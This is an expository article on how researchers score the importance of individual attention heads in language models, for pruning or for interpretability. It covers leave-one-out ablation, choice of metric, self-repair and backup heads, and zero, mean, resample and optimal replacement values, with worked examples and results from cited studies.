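# Scoring the importance of individual attention heads

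## What an importance score for an attention head measures

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, and its attention heads carry information from one word of a text to another. Large models have thousands of heads; Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. An importance score measures how much a model depends on a given head. Researchers rank heads by this score mainly to decide which to delete so that the model runs faster (pruning), or which few to study when they want to know how the model does something. Different types of score can rank the same heads very differently, partly because "importance" covers more than one property of a head.

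### What a head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for each token's vector and adds it. Researchers call the running total in each vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one number, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

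Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time, and a set of attention heads, which work between tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the basic action of a head as moving information: it reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. At token i, the head compares that token with every token j up to and including i and computes a match score for each. Softmax turns the match scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those tokens and multiplies it by learned matrices of its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as

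head output at token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, xⱼ is the vector at token j, and W combines the head's learned matrices. The weights fix where the information comes from. W fixes what the head copies and in what form.

The original description of the transformer has a layer stack the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiply that by a single output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut the output matrix into blocks, one per head, multiply each head's result by its own block, and add up the products. The answer is identical:

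attention output of a layer = head₁ + head₂ + … + headₙ

A head output is one term of this sum, and a sum is easy to edit. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable ξ in front of each term:

attention output = ξ₁·head₁ + ξ₂·head₂ + … + ξₙ·headₙ

The model is intact when every ξ is 1. Setting one ξ to 0 removes that head and leaves the other terms of the layer unchanged, but later layers then receive a different residual stream and may compute something else. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) calls the same variable a gate, g, and lets it take values between 0 and 1 during training. Other papers write it as m or z. Setting a gate to 0 is the simplest form of ablation, which means replacing a head's output with something that does not carry the head's information about the current input.

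The gate has to act on a head before the output matrix mixes the heads together. It is easy to write code that instead overwrites one slice of the layer's finished output, but that slice contains a little of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this mistake on a copying task. The effects from the faulty ablation correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

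### Rankings for pruning and rankings for study

Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of score, starting with the lowest. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model, and 40% of those in BERT, a 2018 language model, before quality dropped noticeably. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster.

Voita and colleagues had both purposes in mind. They scored the heads in the encoder of a translation model, the part that processes the source sentence, and then looked at what the top-ranked heads attended to. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some followed grammatical relations such as verb to subject, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. They then pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads, which lowered the model's BLEU score by 0.15 (BLEU measures a translation's overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale). The heads with these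 recognisable functions were pruned last.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) scored heads only to study a model. The model tended to choose the answer option with a certain name, even when a description pointed to a different option. The researchers ablated each of its 448 heads in turn and measured how much the preference for the named option shrank. The preference averaged 7.5 logits before ablation, and twenty-one heads changed it by more than one logit. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for 29% of the summed positive effect over all heads, so a shortlist of ten would miss most of the measured effect.

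A score that works well for pruning may work badly for understanding a model, and vice versa. Pruning depends on the bottom of the ranking, which has to stay correct as multiple heads are removed. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) points out that removing any head changes the gradients and representations in the remaining model, so scores from the intact model become outdated and need recomputing at each step. Someone who wants to understand a model cares about the top of the ranking, and may be just as interested in a head whose role other heads can fill as in one that has no substitute.

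Ranking heads across the whole model also requires choosing how to normalise their scores. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes dividing each score by either the total for its layer or the total for the entire model. Suppose one head scores 0.3 in a layer whose scores add up to 0.4, and another scores 2 in a layer whose scores add up to 4. Dividing by the layer total ranks the first head higher, with a share of 75% against 50%, while dividing by the model total ranks the second higher because its raw score is larger. Michel and colleagues normalised by layer, so their pruning order depends on that choice.

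### Four heads and their effects

An invented model with four heads, A, B, C and D, illustrates the different meanings of importance. Its performance is 4 if A or B is present (having both adds nothing more), plus 2 if C is present, minus 1 if D is present. The full model scores 5.

| Heads removed | Performance | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | – |
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
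| D | 6 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 4 |

A head's leave-one-out effect is how many points the model loses when that head is removed and all the others stay in place. In this model the effects are A 0, B 0, C 2 and D −1. By this measure A and B look unimportant, but the model loses 4 of its 5 points when both are removed.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this arrangement as an OR gate because either component is enough, so breaking only one changes nothing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates the difficulty to what philosophers of causation call overdetermination. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then when two components are each sufficient for the effect, neither counts as a cause. Mueller argues that experiments which change one component at a time will systematically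 miss such causes.

Partial versions of A and B occur in trained networks. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four first-layer heads together lowered accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151. Removing them one at a time left accuracy at 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. The four separate losses add up to 0.366, about half of the joint loss of 0.692. Removing a control set of four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy. Heads outside the group a researcher has picked can also be redundant with it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which respond to a repeated token by attending to whatever followed it the first time. Ablating the five strongest in each model destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from repeated text. The lowest figure was in GPT-2-large, where other heads were evidently able to produce most of the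 gain. Sometimes the replacement becomes active only after the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which self-repair made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect.

A head's importance can depend on which other heads are present. Head A's importance is 4 if B has been removed and 0 if B is present, so no single number is right for both cases. Shapley values address this by averaging a head's effect over all the orders in which heads could be added to the model.

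The size of a head's output is another property. The performance rule for A and B doesn't determine how large their outputs are, and either head could write a long vector that the model can do without. Because the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream (setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation), Ferrando and colleagues can split a logit into one contribution per head. This method, called direct logit attribution, measures what a head adds directly to the answer and leaves out anything that later layers do with the head's output.

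*MJev-Spatial* (2026) measures these quantities separately for the 16 readout heads of a spatial-reasoning model. It reports how strongly each head separates the candidate answers, its share of the total response, and the effect of removing it. The heads mostly favoured the same candidates but differed in strength, which the paper interprets as redundancy. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) chose six heads to ablate by the direction in which they pushed the output, by the amount they contributed, or by a combination of the two. For correctly detected positives, ablating the six heads chosen by the combined score lowered F1 (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) the most, by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for direction and 0.007 for contribution. For correctly rejected negatives, choosing by direction alone did the most damage. All of these losses are small relative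 to the starting F1 of about 0.91, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring any of the three scores.

An importance score can be signed or absolute, and the choice affects how it ranks harmful heads such as D. Real models have such heads. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 heads of a translation model's encoder one at a time, only 8 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and half of those raised it. A signed score ranks D last, at −1, while an absolute score ranks it second, at 1, above A and B. Pruning two heads by the signed score would remove D and then A or B, raising performance to 6. Pruning by the absolute score would remove A and B, lowering performance to 1. The absolute score is better for study, since a head that reliably pushes towards the wrong answer is worth explaining.

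### The metric behind the score

The invented model comes with a performance number. For a real one somebody has to choose it, and four choices recur.

- Loss is the quantity that training minimises. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens.
- The log-probability of the right token is the same quantity without the minus sign, for a single answer of interest.
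- Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.
- Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's top answer is correct.

A useful head lowers the loss and raises the other three metrics, so subtracting in the wrong order reverses the ranking. *MJev-Spatial* subtracts in whichever order makes a positive difference mean that keeping the head helps.

The metrics also change by different amounts for the same change in a logit. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and the model has only two possible answers. The effect of removing the head depends on how far the right answer's logit was above the other one.

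| Metric | Right answer ahead by 4 logits | Right answer ahead by 1 logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 → 2 | 1 → −1 |
| Log-probability | −0.02 → −0.13 | −0.31 → −1.31 |
| Probability | 98% → 88% | 73% → 27% |
| Accuracy | right → right | right → wrong |

Logit difference falls by 2 in both cases. Log-probability hardly changes when the model is already confident, and accuracy changes only when the drop switches the model's answer. For this reason, and because heads add to logits, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree. They also warn that it can rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

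Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, likewise recommend logit difference. One of their test tasks was completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the logit difference is the logit of Mary minus that of John. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified two main heads that lower the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda altered the prompts by swapping names, they found both heads using logit difference but only one using probability.

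A coarse metric can make a head look redundant when it is not. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined cases where a vision-language model answers from prior knowledge instead of the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads flipped some answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, no single head's removal was enough. The corresponding figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. These flip results resemble the case of A and B, but single removals still cut the answer's logit margin by between 0.2 and 1.7. Each of those heads contributed part of the effect, but a count of flipped answers misses any contribution too small to flip an answer by itself.

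### Comparing two rankings

Three measures of agreement are common, and they can differ widely when applied to the same scores, as with the signed and absolute leave-one-out scores of the four-head model. For heads A, B, C and D, the signed scores are 0, 0, 2 and −1, and the absolute scores are 0, 0, 2 and 1.

Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to falling on a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1 and uses the sizes of the scores, so a few very large values can dominate it. For the two lists above, it is 0.62. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the heads' ranks, with tied heads sharing their average rank. It counts each head equally, however small its effect, and is 0.33 for the same lists. Top-k overlap is the percentage of the top k heads that the two rankings share. With k = 1 it is 100%, because C leads both lists. With k = 2 it is 50%,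 because D is second in the absolute ranking and A or B is second in the signed ranking.

The choice of measure matters just as much in published comparisons. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, scored the heads of Llama-3.1-70B both by direct intervention and by a cheaper gradient estimate. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, and their top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads. This overlap is far beyond chance, since the top 20s of two random rankings of 5,120 heads would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average. However, both figures mainly describe the heads with large effects and leave the order of the other 5,100 almost unexamined, which would matter to someone choosing which heads to prune.

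A score can also capture the order of effects better than their size. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made a similar comparison on the layers of two robot-control models. For GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was 0.946 and the Spearman correlation was 0.972. For π0.5, both were near 0.1. In a further comparison on π0.5, Spearman was about 2.5 times higher while Pearson barely changed. The paper interprets this as better agreement on the order of the layers but continued failure on the size of their effects.

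## Removing one head and measuring the damage

The most direct way to score a head is to switch it off and see how much worse the model performs. The change in performance is the head's leave-one-out effect. Measuring it requires no theory of what the head does, so it often serves as a reference for scores that take less compute.

### The procedure and its cost

Computing the score for every head takes six steps:

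1. Choose a calibration set (the inputs on which to score the heads) and a metric.
2. Run the intact model on the calibration set and record the average of the metric.
3. Set one head's gate to 0 for every token and leave all the other gates at 1.
4. Run the model on the same inputs and record the new average.
5. Subtract the new average from the old one, or the reverse if the metric is a loss, so that a positive number means the head was helping.
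6. Set the gate back to 1 and move on to the next head.

Replacing the output with something other than zeros can give different scores.

Huang followed these steps on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Each input in the calibration set was four random common words, a full stop, and the first three words again. For example, the correct next word after "river lamp sugar horse. river lamp sugar" is "horse". The metric was the log-probability of the correct next word.

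Testing every head takes as many forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) as the number of layers times the number of heads per layer, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026). GPT-2 small therefore needs 144 passes over the calibration set, plus one for the intact model. Huang's full set of experiments, which also covered a second task and a faulty version of ablation, took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor with no graphics card.

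Scoring every head in Llama-3.1-70B takes 5,121 passes, about 35 times as many as in GPT-2 small. Each pass also takes several hundred times as much computation, because the model has 70 billion parameters and GPT-2 small has 124 million. The total on the same inputs is about 20,000 times as much computation. A program can avoid nearly half of this by storing the intact model's results and restarting from the layer of the silenced head, since nothing before that layer changes. Even with this shortcut, testing every pair of heads is impractical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and Llama-3.1-70B has about 13 million.

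### Early results on a translation model

In 2019, Michel and colleagues applied this procedure to the 96 encoder heads of an English-to-French translation model. The intact model had a BLEU score of 36.05. The most harmful removal lowered it by 0.53 points and the most beneficial raised it by 0.24. Of the 96 removals, 71 raised the score, nearly all by amounts too small to distinguish from noise.

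To separate real changes from noise, they repeatedly drew random samples of the test sentences and checked whether each change persisted. The 8 significant changes mentioned earlier passed this test at the 1% level, at which about one head in 96 would pass by chance.

They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model, which doesn't mean that most heads do nothing. They also tried removing all the heads in a layer except the best one. The score fell by less than 0.4 points for five of the six encoder layers and by 1.31 for the first. But it fell by 13.56 points when they cut the last layer of the heads that let the French output attend to the English source down to a single head. The heads with the largest effects when removed individually tended to have large effects on text from another domain too. Single-head removal was a worse guide to pruning than a gradient score.

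### Checks that change the ranking

Huang asked when a leave-one-out score supports a claim that a head causes a behaviour, and found that the answer depends on several routine choices.

A head's score depends on where in the layer the program sets values to zero. Huang found existing code that made the mistake described earlier, zeroing a slice of the layer's finished output. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model related to GPT-2, the correlation between faulty and correct scores was 0.001, and the two top-five lists again had no head in common. A simple test catches the error by checking that the program changes only the chosen head's part of the input to the output matrix, and that undoing the change restores the original answer exactly.

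Accuracy can also hide a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying items right and 0% of a set of simple additions. On the additions, accuracy cannot fall any further, so no head can appear to matter. On copying, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, a probability of about 44%, so the model could become much less confident without making a mistake. Log-probability can still change in both cases, and Huang used it for all the later tests.

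Another problem is that some of the top heads picked from 144 noisy measurements will be there by luck. Huang split the 200 copying items in half, chose the five highest-scoring heads on one half, and measured them on the other. The two halves ranked the heads very similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66.

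That number means little without a baseline for removing other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029. Another 1,000 sets, with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, averaged 0.051. Matching layers matters because four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the model. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

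Huang also tested whether these heads matter for copying in particular or for everything the model does. Removing them hurt copying by about 0.41 and the additions by about 0.27. The gap of 0.139 was larger than for most random sets, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to have a gap at least as large by chance. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 items per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The gap shrank to 0.056, and the share of random sets expected to match it rose to 27.4%. On DistilGPT2, the gap was 0.492 and no random set matched it.

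The evidence for heads specific to copying failed on GPT-2 small and held on the other model. Both models are small and from the same family, and Huang tested only replacement by zeros and one way of splitting the items. Still, someone who relied only on the ranking for GPT-2 small would have reported five "copying heads", even though removing them damages arithmetic about two-thirds as much as it damages copying.

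### Self-repair

These checks help establish that a measured effect is real, but they don't help when the effect is too small because other parts of the model made up for the missing head. Comparing the leave-one-out effect with the head's direct effect measures this compensation. The direct effect is the amount the head itself adds to the right answer's logit, as estimated by direct logit attribution.

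In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* that the leave-one-out effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of the 7-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. This is surprising because removal can also deprive later layers of information they need, so the leave-one-out effect would be expected to be at least as large. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and recorded how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer.

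After an ablation, a later attention layer sometimes contributed much more than before, a behaviour called the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. Around the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Earlier researchers suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment removed entire layers, which is an important limitation for scoring individual heads.

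Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads. They ran Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its own training data, and repeated the test on other models. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the leave-one-out effect is less than half of the head's contribution.

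Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads in every model family they tried. It was rarely complete, and for the same head, the rest of the model might make up for nearly everything on one token and nothing on the next. Sometimes it made up for more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without the head. This may be one reason why removing a useful head can raise a score. They suggest that self-repair may also help explain how Michel and colleagues could remove so many heads with little damage.

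Part of the effect comes from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length just before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the right answer's logit is 15 and the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, the remaining contributions gain 0.3. That offsets most of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication because the ratios are unstable.

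Another part comes from neurons in feed-forward layers that partly cancel what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the models examined, a few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

Self-repair can change a ranking only if it hides a larger share of some heads' effects than of others'. Rushing and Nanda argue that the most important heads usually score so far above the rest that they stay on top even when their effects are greatly understated, and that borderline heads are the ones at risk of being misranked. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that induction heads did not seem to undergo self-repair. If so, a leave-one-out ranking would favour induction heads over other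 kinds of heads that contribute just as much.

### Backup heads

In one well-studied case, self-repair hides the importance of a group of heads. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary, three heads known as name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had labelled backup name movers, increased their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57.

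Leave-one-out scores underrate name movers, because backups compensate when one is removed, and underrate backups, because they have little to do while the name movers are in place. Gong and colleagues measured how well various scores separate the eight backups from the other heads. Leave-one-out effects reached 0.603, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also prove that a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model can look identical to a useless head, so no score based only on each head's behaviour in the intact model can tell them apart.

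Their alternative is to remove a known group of heads first, and then score each remaining head by how much its leave-one-out effect grows:

conditional score = effect of removing the head after the group is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

In the four-head example, suppose the group contains only head A. Removing B from the intact model does no damage, but removing it after A does 4 units of damage, so B scores 4. Removing C does 2 units of damage either way, so C scores 0. D also scores 0. In GPT-2 small, with effect measured as the change in all the model's logits, the method separated the backup heads with a score of 0.941. With other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, that score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads and not just on disturbing the model.

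Computing the conditional score takes two passes per candidate head, far fewer than testing all pairs would. But a researcher has to know which group to remove, and the evidence outside this task is weaker. On twelve further tests of several kinds of head, the score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

### Backups or counterweights

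*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablation are already at work in the intact model and follow the same rule before and after the ablation. It therefore disputes the suggestion, carried by the word "backup", that these components switch on when something breaks.

Their test was to weaken a signal gradually instead of deleting it. In four language models they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement on whether a statement was true or false. They set the strength λ of that signal to different levels, where 1 is the intact model, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal the opposite statement would produce. They then measured what each later component contributed to the verdict. A spare part would stay at its usual level until the signal was weak enough, and then jump. Most components instead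 followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −1.5. It contributes −0.5 in the intact model, which works against the right verdict, and 1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who compares only those two values will think the component started compensating for the missing signal, although it followed the same rule in both cases.

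Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted fairly well the contributions at levels in between. In GPT-2 small, the method could be applied to ten of the heads involved in the John and Mary task. Seven of these followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

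The evidence comes mainly from one true/false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ among other components. They also found that layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures need not conflict, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite may not. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits the counterweight account quite well, though three steps are too few to rule out a switch.

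Both accounts predict that a leave-one-out score understates the head's importance by the same amount. They differ on whether a researcher should describe the heads that compensate as backups, as in the first account, or as regular parts of the computation, as in the second.

### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether larger models repair themselves as well as small ones. They gave the same kind of name-completion task to six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they silenced enough name-retrieving heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the right name, then measured how much the model's preference for that name actually fell.

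| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative loss means that the model did slightly better after the ablation. In the three smallest models, these heads would have had ablation scores of zero or below.

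Much of the difference comes from heads that lower the logit of a name after earlier heads have raised it. In the smallest model, these heads lower the right answer by about 1.1 logits, and much of that is recovered when the earlier heads are removed. In the largest model, they lower it by only 0.2, so there is less to recover. Other heads still compensate in the largest model, since preventing the main ones from responding raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

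These results come from one task and from removing sets of heads, so they do not show how much single-head scores improve with model size. Size alone also does not determine how much of the damage models from different families repair. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, more than twice the share that Pythia-6.9B repaired. However, McGrath and colleagues, who tested Chinchilla, removed whole layers, measured factual recall and replaced outputs with those from other prompts instead of zeros.

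## What to put in a removed head's place

Setting a head's gate to 0 replaces its output with zeros. Researchers also use other replacement values, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two heads. Huang, whose leave-one-out scores all used zeros, lists this as a limitation. A head's output is never exactly zero in training, so part of a measured effect may come from giving the model an unfamiliar value.

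### Four kinds of ablation

Let h(x) be a head's output on input x, let x′ be another input from the calibration set, and let a be the value that replaces h(x).

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | Everything the head adds, including any part that is the same on every input |
| Mean | a = average of h(x′) over the calibration set | The part of the head's output that varies from input to input |
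| Resample | a = h(x′) | The difference between the head's outputs on x and on x′ |
| Optimal | a = the constant that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) | The loss that remains after the best possible constant replacement |

In the last row, M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction when a replaces the head's output, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are.

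*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on input x is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

A head has a separate output at every token, so a researcher also has to choose between one average over the whole text and one for each position. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged separately for each position over 20,000 prompts. Because the prompts had different lengths, only the longest reached the last position. The mean there was that prompt's own output, so replacing the output with it would have removed nothing. They solved this by using one shared average for all the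 later positions.

The score from resample ablation depends on whether the researcher draws x′ at random or writes it specially, for example by taking the sentence about John and Mary and changing only the names. Li and Janson call the second version counterfactual ablation. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, the score measures what the names contribute, not the grammar. Copying an output from a chosen input is also the basic step of activation patching.

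There are rarer variants too. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared zeros with the output of a different, randomly chosen head.

### An example in which the ranking flips

Suppose a model's output is the sum of the numbers produced by two heads. Head 1 produces 3.2 on half of the inputs and 2.8 on the other half, so its mean is 3. Head 2 produces 1.5 on half of the inputs and −0.5 on the other half, so its mean is 0.5. A head's score is the average squared change in the model's output when that head's number is replaced.

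Under zero ablation, head 1 scores (3.2² + 2.8²) / 2 = 9.04 and head 2 scores (1.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 1.25. Under mean ablation, head 1's output always changes by 0.2, which gives a score of 0.04, and head 2's always changes by 1, which gives a score of 1. Under resample ablation, half the time the other input has the same value, so nothing changes. The other half of the time, head 1's output changes by 0.4 and head 2's by 2, so their scores average 0.08 and 2.

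| Ablation | Head 1 | Head 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.04 | 1.25 | Head 1 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 1 | Head 2 |
| Resample | 0.08 | 2 | Head 2 |
| Optimal | 0.04 | 1 | Head 2 |

Two formulas produce all of these numbers:

score with a constant a = variance of the head's output + (mean − a)²

score with resampling = 2 × variance of the head's output

The first formula is smallest when a equals the mean, so mean ablation and optimal ablation are the same here. Li and Janson note that this holds whenever the rest of the model is linear in the head's output and the loss is a squared distance.

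Both rankings are correct. Head 1 explains why the model's output is around 3.5 rather than 0.5, and head 2 explains most of the differences between inputs. Zeros are the right choice for finding where the model's typical answer comes from. The other three are better for finding how the model tells inputs apart, and they always give the same order in a linear model like this one. Real models are not linear, so the three can give different orders.

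### How a replacement can do damage of its own

Suppose the model above also has a later neuron that subtracts 5 from the output whenever the two heads sum to less than 2. In the intact model the sum is at least 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, so the neuron never switches on. Setting head 1 to zero lowers the sum to at most 1.5, which switches the neuron on for every input. Head 1's score then includes 5 points of damage from a neuron responding to sums outside the range it saw in training. Setting head 1 to its mean of 3 instead keeps the sum at 2.5 or higher, so the neuron stays off.

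Zeros are less disruptive in a model trained with dropout because, as Li and Janson point out, its later layers learn to treat a zero as "no information". However, retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one the researcher wanted to study. It also tends to spread the same work across many components, which makes each one harder to interpret.

Resampling avoids unfamiliar values, since the head produces h(x′) on some input. But this value can carry specific information that is wrong for x. For example, if a name-mover head's output comes from a sentence whose answer is "Alice", the ablation removes the head's support for "Mary" and adds support for "Alice".

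Li and Janson give the example of a model with two inputs and two labels that relies on a single component to choose between them. Without the component's information, the model should give each label 50%. If it instead receives the component's output for the other input, it confidently chooses the wrong label. Suppose the intact model is 99% sure of the right label, and the loss is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The loss is then 0.64 for the 50–50 answer and 4.5 for the confidently wrong one. Random resampling picks the same input half the time, which gives no loss, so its average loss is 2.25, more than three times the loss from missing information alone.

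Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a head's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried about the input. Spoofing is the extra damage when the replacement value gives later layers false or contradictory information. They argue that an importance score should measure only deletion.

Spoofing tends to grow with the number of words that differ between the two inputs, because a head's output at one token often reflects that token and its neighbours. Li and Janson compared resampling on two tasks. It did little damage on the first, where all the prompts follow a single template about a start year and an end year, so a random second prompt differs only in the topic and the years. It did much more damage on the second, name completion, where the prompts come from several templates and two sentences may differ at nearly every position.

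Researchers often recommend mean or resample ablation because it keeps the model's internal values closer to those in training. Li and Janson think this is only partly right, because these values depend on each other so closely that one neuron's value is nearly always predictable from others in its layer. Changing one component, even to its mean, therefore almost always creates a combination that the model has never produced. That combination matters if later layers respond differently to it.

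### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to minimize spoofing. They prove that it gives the lowest loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on x. Resampling at random, for example, picks a random constant for each input, so its loss is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. All such replacements delete all of the head's information about x, so if one gives a higher loss than optimal ablation, the difference must be spoofing.

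There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson started each constant at the head's mean output and adjusted it by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used to train neural networks. They did this for all 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, to minimise the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
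|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, optimal ablation produced only 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the other 89% of zero ablation's loss came from spoofing.

The last column compares each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods when a suitable pair of sentences exists. Optimal ablation agreed with it most and zero ablation least. This is good evidence for optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, and Li and Janson have two reservations about it. Its replacement still depends on x, so it may leave some useful information in place, and matched sentences are hard or impossible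 to write for many tasks.

The two methods' losses also differ more than the median suggests. For half of the components, the optimal loss was at least 88.9% of the counterfactual loss, but the average counterfactual loss was more than eight times the average optimal loss. A few components with large effects must account for most of that gap, and researchers are most likely to study these components.

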